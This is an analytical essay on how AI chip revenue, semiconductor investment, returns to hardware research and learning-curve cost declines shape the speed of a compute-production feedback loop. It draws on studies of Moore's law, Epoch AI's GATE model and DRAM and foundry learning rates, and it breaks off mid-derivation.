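# Semiconductor investment, chip output and the speed of a compute-production feedback loop

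## How computing power pays for more chips

In a compute-production loop, AI computing power earns money, the money pays for more chips, and the new chips add to the computing power. These chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, are specialised for training and running AI models. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

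Forecasters study the loop because it could reinforce itself. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that loops running through chips and robots could transform the economy in five to 20 years, even if AI never becomes good at rewriting its own software. Whether chips could drive change that quickly depends on how much computing power an extra dollar buys, and the semiconductor industry has decades of relevant records.

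### Once round the loop

The loop starts with the chips already in service. Analysts measure this stock in H100 equivalents, each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100, a processor that went on sale in 2022. At the start of 2026, the stock exceeded 15 million H100 equivalents and drew over 10 gigawatts of electricity, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

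*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), describes a few ways companies make money from these chips. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing by the GPU-hour. AI labs such as OpenAI charge for their models' output per million tokens (a token is roughly a word) or sell monthly subscriptions. Several labs own no large data centres and rent from the cloud providers, so one chip can bring in rent for its owner and subscription income for the lab that rents it.

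Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern rack of 72 GPUs costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. Cloud firms quote between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent an equivalent rack, and running it costs perhaps $0.2 million. The researchers conclude that a fully used facility pays for itself in about a year, although dividing the installation cost by annual rent minus running costs gives five to eight months.

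That calculation assumes that the rack is never idle and uses quoted prices, although large customers negotiate their own terms. A bigger problem is that a lab may pay its rent with investors' money, so the calculation doesn't prove that the loop pays for itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had together raised roughly $94 billion by October 2025, according to a count cited by 80,000 Hours. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, so the labs' sales don't show what the whole stock of AI chips earns.

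Part of the income goes on new chips. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion, 110 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). In the whole fiscal year that ended in January 2023, it took in $15.0 billion, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI. Current earnings no longer cover all of this buying. By June 2026, the combined capital spending (on factories, buildings and equipment) of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow within months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The rest has to come from savings, lenders or shareholders. Outside money can therefore speed up the loop beyond what revenue alone would allow, as long as lenders and shareholders expect revenue to catch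 up.

In the last step, the new chips join the stock. 80,000 Hours estimates that a chip lasts four to six years, but purchases have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total. If additions grow 2.5-fold each year and few chips retire, about 60 per cent of the stock is less than a year old.

### The production chain

Several kinds of firms turn a buyer's spending into finished chips. A designer, such as Nvidia or AMD, designs the circuit. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, then prints it on thin discs of silicon called wafers, in a factory known as a fab. A fab for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars. TSMC dominates this step, though Samsung also does it. Equipment makers such as ASML and Applied Materials supply the machines, and only ASML makes those for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns.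 Memory makers such as Micron and Samsung provide high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC's main version for AI chips is CoWoS. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro then build the units into servers.

Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main segments of this chain as oligopolies with high profit margins, which affect how much of a chip buyer's money reaches a factory. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, was 74.8 per cent in the October quarter, so about $25 of every $100 of its sales went on making the product. TSMC's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $13.84 billion on revenue of $46.72 billion, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That is about 30 per cent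 of revenue. If TSMC received the whole $25 and invested it at that rate, about $7.50 of the original $100 would go into fabs and equipment. This estimate is rough, because memory makers and server assemblers take part of the $25, and it leaves out what the memory makers invest. But it shows why doubling spending on AI chips need not double spending on the capacity to make them.

Nvidia can also pass demand on to its suppliers by committing to buy from them, which lets a supplier justify a new plant before the sales arrive. Its supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter and to $390 billion in the next, which ended in October 2026. Nvidia attributed the second increase mainly to multi-year agreements for memory. More than half of the $390 billion falls in the fiscal year that begins early in 2027.

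Chip suppliers decide for themselves how much to build. In October, TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth from slightly over 40 per cent to 44 per cent but left its capital budget for the year at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The company does expect to spend more over 2026–2028 than in the previous three years.

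### More chips and better chips

Money can increase computing power by two routes. The production route makes more chips of a given kind by adding fabs, machines and wafers. The technology route uses research and design to improve what each chip can do or lower its cost. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note from Forethought, draws this distinction for a future in which AI does the research at firms like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and robots build the fabs. The loop through money doesn't need that automation, because revenue can pay human engineers and builders to pursue the same two routes.

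The production and research routes differ in timing. New fabs take years to build, and until they open, the production route can add little beyond fuller use of existing fabs. Research is delayed for a different reason. Davidson and colleagues explain in a footnote that technology depends on all the effort put into it so far, so doubling the number of researchers overnight does not double the level of technology. They therefore measure cumulative input, counting 200 people working for a year as twice as much as 100 people working for the same time.

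One investment often buys both more chips and better ones. A fab for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its newest generation in volume production, adds wafers and makes better chips on them. This makes it hard to separate spending on quantity from spending on quality, but analysts can divide the resulting growth in computing power. An Epoch AI analysis cited in *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank IAPS, attributes about 40 per cent of the growth in the computing power used to train AI models to more chips, 27 per cent to better chips and 33 per cent to longer training runs. More chips therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the gain from hardware.

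### Elasticity

In economics, an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity responds to a one per cent change in another. If the price of a chip rises by 10 per cent and makers supply 5 per cent more chips, the supply elasticity is 0.5.

How much chip output rises in response to demand depends on the time span. In the first months after a jump in demand, chipmakers have only the fabs they already own. If those are full, output barely rises and the extra money mostly pushes up the price. Over several years, chipmakers can build more fabs, so the same rise in price leads to many more chips. The short-run elasticity of supply can therefore be near zero even when the long-run elasticity is large, and an estimate that doesn't state its time span is of little use here.

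Supply elasticity also determines how a bigger budget divides between higher prices and more chips, because spending is price times quantity. If the elasticity is again 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in price increases chip output by 0.5 per cent and spending by about 1.5 per cent, so a third of the extra spending goes to more chips. With an elasticity of 4, the share is four-fifths.

The revenue side of the loop also has an elasticity, which is the percentage increase in revenue from 1 per cent more computing power. 80,000 Hours reports that frontier AI companies have increased their computing power by about 3–4 times a year and their revenue by about 4–5 times. The midpoints of those ranges imply about 1.2 per cent more revenue for each 1 per cent more computing power. The article gives a plausible reason for a figure above 1: extra chips let a company both run more copies of its models and train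 better models.

But the ratio does not isolate the effect of the chips. Software improved over the same years and customers got used to the products, so some of the revenue would have come without the extra hardware. 80,000 Hours also notes that competition between labs and the shrinking usefulness of additional AI could lower the ratio, but judges that neither has yet been strong enough to offset the gains.

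### An identity for the growth of computing power

The computing power that buyers get in a year equals what they spend multiplied by performance per dollar, the computing operations per second that one dollar of chip spending buys. In logarithms the multiplication becomes an addition:

growth of computing power bought = growth of spending + growth of performance per dollar

Counting growth in doublings (logarithms to base 2) keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose spending doubles in a year and performance per dollar improves by 30 per cent, the round numbers that 80,000 Hours uses. The computing power bought then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.3 = 2.6. Spending contributes 1 doubling and performance per dollar 0.38, for a total of 1.38 doublings a year, or one about every nine months.

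The measured pace is close to that. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock of computing power follows sales with a delay. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the stock grew 2.6 times in the year to November 2026.

In the surge of 2023, by contrast, nearly all the growth in computing power bought came from higher spending. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's chips add up to sales of about 92,000 H100 equivalents, for $2.7 billion, in the first quarter of 2023, and about 571,000, for $15.4 billion, a year later. Computing power bought rose 6.2 times and spending 5.7 times, so performance per dollar rose only 9 per cent. The estimates assign each model one fixed price, $25,000 for an H100, so they miss any change in what customers paid, but even a generous allowance for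 that would not change the overall finding.

The identity is useful because its two terms, growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar, depend on different links of the loop. It is true by definition, so it does not show what causes what. Growth in spending depends on how much revenue the chips bring in, how much of it their owners reinvest, and how much outside money is added. Growth in performance per dollar depends on research, on how far production costs fall as makers gain experience, and on the price makers charge. The two terms also affect each other through that price. If spending grows faster than the fabs' capacity, chip prices rise, which slows growth in performance per dollar and offsets part of the growth in spending.

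### Fading, steady or accelerating

Growth in a feedback loop can speed up, hold steady or slow down. Davidson and colleagues give an example in which 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and 2 of those are reinvested as new input, so the input grows by 1 per cent. Once the input reaches 400 units, with the same share of output reinvested, growth stays at 1 per cent if output has doubled to 40 units. Growth rises to 1.25 per cent if output has reached 50 units, and falls to 0.75 per cent if it has reached only 30. In the slowing case the input still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. For chips, growth holds steady or speeds up only if twice as much computing power earns enough to buy at least twice as much new computing power each year.

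Davidson and colleagues use r for the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. For chip research, r is the number of times performance doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research input. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, until physical limits bring r down. They consider r "comfortably above 1" for chip technology and "robustly above 1" for chip production. They put the chance that each loop alone would sustain accelerating progress at very roughly 65 per cent for technology and 80 per cent for production. They call the work a rough research note, and the percentages leave out regulation and other human bottlenecks. The production figure also assumes robots that can build chip factories unaided. Today's loop requires buying human labour, land and scarce machines, so it may well perform worse.

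The loop could also fade for lack of revenue. 80,000 Hours argues that without capable robots, more disembodied intelligence eventually adds so little value that an additional chip earns less than it costs to make.

A loop can accelerate and still be slow if owners reinvest little of their revenue or if each cycle has to wait years for a fab. It can also run very fast for a while on borrowed money and then fade. We therefore need to use the historical record to estimate separately how fast the loop could run and whether past relations between spending, output and performance would make it fade, hold steady or accelerate.

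## What research spending has bought

The technology route around the loop depends on how much chips improve when companies do more research. Economists study this with an ideas production function, an equation that relates how fast a technology improves to the research going into it and to how advanced it already is. Charles Jones introduced the standard version in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. Economists have since applied it to particular technologies, including computer hardware, and AI forecasters use it to predict how fast chips will improve.

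### The ideas production function

For chips, the equation is:

dH/dt = θ × L^λ × H^(1−β)

H is the performance of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the operations per second that a dollar buys. The left-hand side is the speed at which H improves. L is research input, usually a number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing both sides by H gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

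growth rate of H = θ × L^λ × H^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster performance grows when more researchers work on the problem at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes performance grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes it grow only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0, extra researchers make no difference and the technology improves by itself.

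The exponent β (beta) describes how the difficulty of improving a technology changes as it advances. When β is positive, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. With β at 0.2 and λ at 1, for example, a technology that has improved 32-fold needs twice as many researchers to keep improving at the same rate, because 32^0.2 is 2. With β at 0, a fixed number of researchers could sustain the same rate of improvement forever.

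The returns to research, r, combine the two exponents. Suppose research and performance have both grown at constant rates for a long time. The growth rate of H is then constant, so the right-hand side of the equation must be constant too. That can happen only if the boost from extra researchers exactly offsets the rising difficulty:

λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of H

Rearranging gives:

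r = λ/β = growth rate of H ÷ growth rate of L

An analyst can therefore estimate r by dividing one historical growth rate by another, without knowing λ or β. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production*, an Epoch AI survey of methods, and consider it suitable for rough estimates. They show that it works well when research input rises steadily and λ is large, but can mislead when λ is small.

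The equation also shows why Davidson and colleagues count cumulative research. If λ is 1, H^β rises linearly with cumulative research, so once the early years are a small part of the total, each doubling of that total produces r doublings of performance.

### Four decades of Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to keep those doublings coming. They treated the output side as steady growth of 35 per cent a year, a figure that the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020) also gives in its summary of the work. (This is a continuously compounded rate. From one year to the next, the count rises by about 41 per cent.)

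Research input is measured as the total research and development (R&D) spending of semiconductor companies divided by the wages of skilled workers. This gives an approximate number of researchers. If a company's budget doubles only because salaries have doubled, it has no more researchers than before, and the adjusted figure doesn't change.

Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If λ is 1, their data give a β of about 0.2 and an r of about 5.

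Between 1971 and 2014, the period the data cover, a quantity that doubles every two years doubles 21.5 times, growing about three-million-fold. An 18-fold rise in research is 4.2 doublings, or 6.7 per cent a year. Dividing 21.5 by the unrounded number of research doublings gives 5.2, as does dividing the annual growth rates, 35 per cent by 6.7 per cent. With λ at 1, β is the inverse, 0.19.

An r of 5 is consistent with the paper's finding that ideas got harder to find, and both come from the same numbers. Each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971. But chips became millions of times denser over that period, so difficulty rose very slowly relative to progress. Companies could maintain the growth rate by doubling their research roughly once a decade.

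The figures for the whole economy are very different. For US total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of about 3.1, which means an r of about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues got 0.27 by dividing productivity growth of 1.41 per cent a year by research growth of 5.15 per cent a year, both for 1948 to 2014. Research grew at broadly similar rates in semiconductors and the whole economy, so nearly all of the difference in r comes from how fast output grew.

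### How forecasters use the estimate

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that each doubling of all hardware R&D inputs has led to about five doublings of performance per dollar, a figure that appears in several forecasts of AI progress. These inputs include laboratories, machines and test wafers as well as people. Forethought expects a smaller gain from doubling only the thinking, which is what AI researchers would supply. Revenue from AI chips can pay for both the thinking and the equipment, so the figure for all inputs better suits a feedback loop in which that revenue funds research.

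Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff, the transition to AI that can do nearly all human work, estimated r using data on graphics processors from 2006 to 2022. Its central estimate was about 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, according to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the world economy. Davidson covered a later period than most of the Moore's law data and measured processor performance instead of transistor counts. The similar result suggests that an r of about five isn't specific to transistor counts. But as Erdil and colleagues point out, Davidson also divided one growth rate by another, so his estimate shares any weakness in that method.

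*GATE* uses the same equation, except that its research input is money. Epoch AI assumes that the world spends about $100 billion a year on hardware R&D. It started from the 2022 R&D budgets of a few large companies, including $17.5 billion at Intel, $5.5 billion at TSMC and $5.3 billion at Nvidia. It then assumed that about 100 companies do significant hardware research, with the second-largest budget half of Intel's, the third-largest a third, and so on. These budgets add up to about $90 billion. Epoch AI rounded this up and allows for the true figure being ten times higher or lower.

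Epoch AI assumes that a 1 per cent rise in research spending increases effective research labour by only 0.35 per cent, so doubling the budget would give 27 per cent more research labour. The rest of the money could go on higher pay for people already in the field, or on recruits who contribute less than their colleagues.

Epoch AI uses a λ of 0.4 for the effect of that labour. It took this number from work by Erdil and colleagues on Stockfish, an open-source chess program, because the Stockfish data were by far the best available. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.35 gives the λ of 0.14 that *GATE* applies to hardware research spending. This parameter is therefore not based on any direct measurement of chip research, and Epoch AI gives it a wide range, from 0.0625 to 1.

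Epoch AI divided 0.4 by Davidson's 5.2 to get a β of 0.077. The model's long-run return to a doubling of spending is then 0.14 ÷ 0.077, or about 1.8 doublings of performance per dollar. This is much lower than five, entirely because of the factor of 0.35. The adjustment makes sense if Davidson's 5.2 is a return to research labour. If it is already a return to spending, *GATE* applies the discount twice.

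### Why λ and r measure different things

The 0.14 in one forecast and the 5 in another measure different things, so they don't show that forecasters disagree by a factor of 35. The first is λ, the immediate effect of more research on the growth rate, and the second is r, the eventual effect on the level of performance.

In *GATE*, performance per dollar initially grows by 27.5 per cent a year. If companies doubled their research spending overnight, that growth rate would rise by a factor of 2^0.14, or about 10 per cent, to 30.3 per cent a year. The extra growth would add up over many years, until performance per dollar was 1.8 doublings higher than it would otherwise have been.

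The table shows how slowly those gains can arrive. It is calculated from the ideas production function, assuming that research doubles overnight and then keeps growing at its old rate. The numbers are extra doublings of performance, compared with no jump in research.

| What doubles, and the exponents | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (λ = 1, β = 0.2) | 0.45 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 5 |
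| Researchers (λ = 0.4, β = 0.08) | 0.15 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Research spending (λ = 0.14, β = 0.077) | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The top two rows have the same r and fit the Moore's law record equally well, but after five years the gain in the top row is more than twice the gain in the second. A forecaster who applies "five doublings" to a loop that runs for only a few years will overstate what research can do in that time, even if five is exactly right in the long run. The speed of a research loop over the next few years depends mostly on λ, while r matters for whether the loop would eventually speed up or fade.

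λ is the harder of the two to measure. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates of λ from earlier studies of research in the United States and other countries. The estimates range from 0.10 to 0.85, and most are below 0.5. Several of those studies measured output in patents, which are a poor guide to how quickly chips improve.

### Did the research cause the progress?

Research spending and chip performance both rose smoothly for decades. Any two quantities that do this will appear closely related, whether or not one drives the other. The ratio of their growth rates can be calculated in either case, so it does not show that the spending caused the improvement.

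Erdil and colleagues tested how serious this problem is, using the TFP data from Bloom and colleagues. The research and productivity series had a correlation of 0.974, which made 67 years of observations about as informative as three independent ones for estimating λ and β separately. The estimate of r was less fragile. When they considered only cases in which λ was above zero, it was 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056.

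The data couldn't establish that λ was above zero. A standard test of whether research had any effect gave a p-value of 0.13, too high to reject the possibility that productivity followed its own trend. Erdil and colleagues concluded that anyone who believes more researchers drove US productivity growth must have other reasons for believing it.

They ran this test on TFP, not on chips, although they say a similar criticism applies to the other cases in the paper. The statistical problem is probably worse for Moore's law. TFP growth speeds up and slows down, which gives a researcher some chance of matching changes in output to changes in input. Bloom and colleagues represent chip progress by a constant growth rate, so there are no changes in output to match. Steady growth of 35 per cent a year is consistent with an r of 5, but also with chips that improve on a fixed timetable however many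 people work on them.

The best reply comes from outside the statistics. TFP is what remains after economists have accounted for labour and capital, so it can rise for reasons unrelated to research, but engineers have to develop the process that makes a denser chip. It's also hard to believe that competing companies would have expanded their research 18-fold over four decades if the extra work achieved nothing. Erdil and colleagues accept that there may be good prior reasons to think that λ is well above zero, and object only to the idea that the dataset proves it.

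The estimate would also hold if cause and effect ran the other way, with chipmakers planning around Moore's law and hiring as many researchers as they needed to stay on schedule. If companies chose their research budgets to hit a target of 35 per cent a year, the growth of those budgets shows how quickly the target got harder to reach, which is what r measures.

These replies make a λ of zero very implausible for chips, but they don't show that the research in the data produced all of the progress. Erdil and colleagues mention that such estimates often miss the contributions of discoveries in neighbouring fields and better scientific equipment. Chipmakers have benefited from both, and from faster computers for designing chips. If half of the 21.5 doublings would have happened without the research that Bloom and colleagues counted, r would be about 2.6. It would fall to 1 only if other sources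 accounted for about four-fifths of the progress.

### What the research series may miss

Measuring research input is difficult for almost any technology. Bloom and colleagues looked at many more cases than they published. They reported "the cases in which we felt most confident" and dropped those for which they couldn't find an input that matched the output. They dropped the price of light, for example, because it fell thanks to work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and nobody has a data series that covers all the relevant research.

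Chips are one of those cases, but a sum of company budgets still leaves out university research and can miss part of the work at equipment makers and at customers such as Google that design their own chips. Erdil and colleagues report that earlier critics argued the Moore's law result changes a lot under other reasonable choices of what to count.

Missing research biases r only if it grew at a different rate from the research in the data. If Bloom and colleagues had captured half of all chip research in every year, their growth rate and r would both be correct. If the missing part grew faster, r is too high. For example, if true research input rose 36-fold instead of 18-fold, it doubled 5.2 times and r falls to 4.2. If it rose only 9-fold, r is 6.8.

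A very narrow measure of research can distort the estimate of r more. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow inputs in a young field often grow much faster than broad ones, because they start from almost nothing. Using one successful company whose research grew 300-fold would give an r of only 2.6. That figure would reflect the company's growth more than the difficulty of improving chips, so a broad measure seems better for the industry as a whole.

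Even so, no plausible error in the research series could by itself bring r down to 1. For that, research input would have had to grow as much as transistor density, about three-million-fold. So r could still be high even if the series is missing large research budgets. A high r is more open to challenge over how credit for the gains is assigned and which measure of performance is used.

Other research supports the broader claim that progress has needed growing research effort. The economist Matt Clancy describes the same pattern across a range of fields in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. A 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, applied the method of Bloom and colleagues outside the United States. These findings make it less likely that rising research effort is a quirk of the chip data, but they can't show that r for chips is 5 rather than 3.

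### Transistors and operations per dollar

A compute-production loop depends on cheap operations. Moore's law describes growth in transistor counts, which is related to the cost of an operation but doesn't track it exactly. Designers can use extra transistors for memory or control circuits instead of arithmetic, and a denser chip may cost more to make. Price indexes for chips are another measure of progress.

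The choice of performance measure affects r directly, because r is the growth rate of performance divided by the growth rate of research. *GATE* starts with performance per dollar growing at 27.5 per cent a year. Dividing this by the 6.7 per cent growth of research in the Moore's law data gives an r of about 4.1. This is only a rough check, because the two rates come from different periods, but it suggests that switching from transistors to operations per dollar lowers the estimate without overturning it. Davidson's range of 4.3 to 7.1, which comes from graphics processors, supports this.

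Physical limits may matter more than the choice of measure. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm, and about a million-fold if it approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that conventional computing needs. If each doubling of research doubled performance five times, the industry would reach a 100-fold improvement, or 6.6 doublings, after expanding its research only about 2.5-fold. So r can't stay at five for long unless researchers find a new paradigm. Epoch AI's *GATE* slows growth gradually as hardware approaches a ceiling, set by default at 100,000 times the performance per dollar at the start of 2025.

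### Spending more in a hurry

The historical estimate also comes from a period when research doubled only about once every ten years, which gave universities time to train engineers and companies time to find useful work for them. An AI boom could double research budgets much faster.

The number of qualified engineers can't double in a year, so companies would compete for the same people and push up their pay. Dividing research spending by average wages removes part of this effect from the historical data. But it assumes that new researchers are as productive as existing ones, which Erdil and colleagues note may be wrong. When a field expands quickly, the last people hired may be less suited to the work. More teams would also pursue the same ideas at the same time, and a λ below 1 represents this duplication.

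Over several decades, the return to a dollar is probably not far below the return to a researcher, though the gap depends on the time span. If skilled pay rises 1 per cent a year faster than prices, for example, a 6.7 per cent annual rise in researchers requires a 7.7 per cent annual rise in inflation-adjusted spending, and each doubling of spending comes with about 4.5 doublings of transistor density. With the factor of 0.35 from *GATE*, the return is only 1.8 doublings.

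The low figure seems more reasonable for a surge in spending, and the high one for a gradual increase. Epoch AI applies 0.35 permanently. That is probably too pessimistic over 20 years, since higher pay should eventually attract more people into chip research, but the long-run return matters little for a surge that lasts only a few years. With the model's default values, doubling the research budget improves performance per dollar by about 14 per cent after five years, on top of the progress that would have happened anyway.

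## How costs have fallen as output accumulated

Chips can also get cheaper because manufacturers get better at making them. A rise in demand gives chipmakers more practice, whether or not they spend more on research. If practice lowers costs, each dollar spent during a boom in AI chips would buy more chips as output grew.

### Wright's law

In 1936, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a given aeroplane falls in a regular way as a factory builds more of them. Economists now apply his rule, known as Wright's law, to many other products:

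cost per unit = a × X^(−b)

X is cumulative output, the total number of units that manufacturers have made so far. The constant a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly cost falls with experience. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the percentage fall in unit cost for each doubling of cumulative output, so:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

At a learning rate of 20 per cent, each doubling of cumulative output reduces the cost to 80 per cent of its previous level, and b is about 0.32. Halving the cost takes about 3.1 doublings (0.8^3.1 ≈ 0.5), so cumulative output has to grow 8.6-fold.

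A company that has made 1 million chips and keeps making 1 million a year would need 7.6 years to halve its unit cost and about 66 more to halve it again. Learning slows sharply unless annual output keeps growing, so a boom could make a large difference.

### What improves in a fab

Most of the learning in a chip factory raises the yield, the share of chips that work. The factory pays to process the whole wafer, including the chips it throws away. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026), a paper on AI chip design, calculates the number of working chips by multiplying the number of chips on each wafer by the yield. The cost of a working chip is the cost of the wafer divided by this number.

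If a $10,000 wafer holds 100 chips, a working chip costs $1,000 at a yield of 10 per cent, $200 at 50 per cent and $111 at 90 per cent. Perfect yield would lower the cost only to $100, so improving the yield of a mature process saves little. Large chips have lower yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect, and AI processors are among the largest chips that fabs make.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as much as 90 per cent of a new chip's output can be defective, and experience can bring the share below 10 per cent. They cite an OECD estimate that yield problems accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the cost of making one type of memory chip in 1982. Raising the yield from 10 to 90 per cent cuts the cost per working chip ninefold. At a 20 per cent learning rate, a reduction of that size takes about ten doublings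 of cumulative output. The early doublings come quickly because a new product starts with almost no cumulative output.

Engineers raise the yield by testing finished wafers, tracing defects to particular steps and adjusting the machines before the next run. They also learn to increase throughput, the number of wafers the same machines can process in a given time, which spreads the cost of the equipment over more chips. Irwin and Klenow note that this learning may require managers to monitor production, in addition to the production itself.

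### Evidence from memory chips

Irwin and Klenow studied dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory in computers, using quarterly data on prices and on shipments by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. The data cover seven generations of chips, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. DRAM suits this kind of study because different firms' chips of the same generation are nearly identical.

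The firms' production costs weren't available, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from a model of competition. In the model, a firm with a large market share charges more above cost than a firm with many rivals:

cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ price elasticity of demand)

The model uses an elasticity of 1.8, so a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by 1.8 per cent. A company's cost is then 44 per cent of its price if it has the whole market, and 90 per cent if it has an 18 per cent share. The arrival of competitors could therefore halve the price of a new chip without any learning, and a study that treated price as cost would wrongly attribute the drop to experience. The model also allows for firms that accept a low price early on because making more chips now will reduce their costs later.

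The estimated learning rates ranged from 10 to 27 per cent and averaged 20 per cent. The average was lower than the 28 per cent that people in the industry usually quoted, a figure Irwin and Klenow traced to average prices and total output between 1964 and 1975.

They also measured how much firms learned from each other. A chip made by another firm added about 0.3 times as much to a company's experience as one of its own, with no clear difference between domestic and foreign firms. Suppose a company has made 10 million chips and its rivals have made 40 million. Its effective experience is 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 22 million chips, more than half of it from rivals. Its cost falls by about 11 per cent if it alone doubles its cumulative output, and by the full 20 per cent if every firm does.

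Little of this experience carried over to the next generation. Irwin and Klenow found an economically important effect in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M chips. In the other five, firms learned far more from their first output of the new chip than they brought from the old one. Consistent with this, seven firms without DRAM experience entered the market when the 64K chip arrived, while five existing producers left. Since a generation lasted only three to five years, most of the benefit of extra output was short-lived.

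The average learning rate is more robust than the rates for individual chip generations. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as experience, the average was still 18 per cent. But the rate for 1M chips dropped from 18.4 to 1.3 per cent, while the rate for 4M chips rose from 18.7 to 31.5 per cent. These swings suggest that the data couldn't reliably separate the effects of experience and time within a single generation.

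Irwin and Klenow also had no data on research that firms did after production began. Some of what they measured as learning may have come from that research. A forecaster who adds a 20 per cent learning rate to the historical returns to research could therefore count some of the improvement twice.

A later study of DRAM makers, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects after accounting for firms selling several generations of chips at once. It also found that firms learn most early in a chip's life, when yields have the most room to improve.

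### Evidence from foundries

AI processors are logic chips, which calculate instead of storing data, and are made by foundries such as TSMC. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) is more directly relevant to them because it uses survey data on what chip designers paid foundries between 2004 and 2019, excluding memory. The revised version of February 2026 gives a learning rate of about 22 per cent.

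Unlike Irwin and Klenow, they found substantial learning across different technologies within a foundry. They say, for example, that TSMC's experience with older chips has made the newest ones easier to produce. If this is right, a new logic process starts with some of the learning from earlier ones. They also found strong spillovers between countries, perhaps because designers and equipment suppliers work with several foundries and pass on what they learn.

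The estimate has changed a lot between drafts. The US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the earlier version, *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), gives a learning rate of only 3.4 per cent, or 4.7 per cent with learning across technologies. That version used data up to 2015. Goldberg and colleagues explain that learning appears much weaker if the model ignores spillovers between countries. This makes sense, because if a small foundry's costs fall through what a large one has learned, its own output will seem to matter less than it does. Still, an estimate that can change from 3.4 to 22 per cent is weak evidence by itself.

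There are other reasons for caution. The survey records a foundry's country but not its owner, so the model treats each country as a single firm. The prices are for wafers, so they may miss yield gains that give the customer more working chips per wafer. Goldberg and colleagues also say the spillovers they estimate may include better equipment, such as improved lithography machines. A foundry benefits from such a machine even if its own output hasn't grown.

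### Experience or elapsed time?

Experience is hard to separate from time in other technologies too. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared Wright's law with several alternatives, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies in areas including chemicals, computer hardware and energy.

One alternative was a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost of any technology falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of output. Another, Goddard's law, links cost to annual production and so represents economies of scale. Nagy and colleagues also tested Wright's law with a one-year delay, as well as two formulas that combined the simpler laws.

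They tested each law by hindcasting, which meant fitting it to the data before a past year and comparing its forecasts with the costs that followed. They repeated this for other years and technologies. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up, also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

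The economist Devendra Sahal had already explained why the forecasts might be so similar. Suppose cost falls at a constant rate m and cumulative output grows at a constant rate g:

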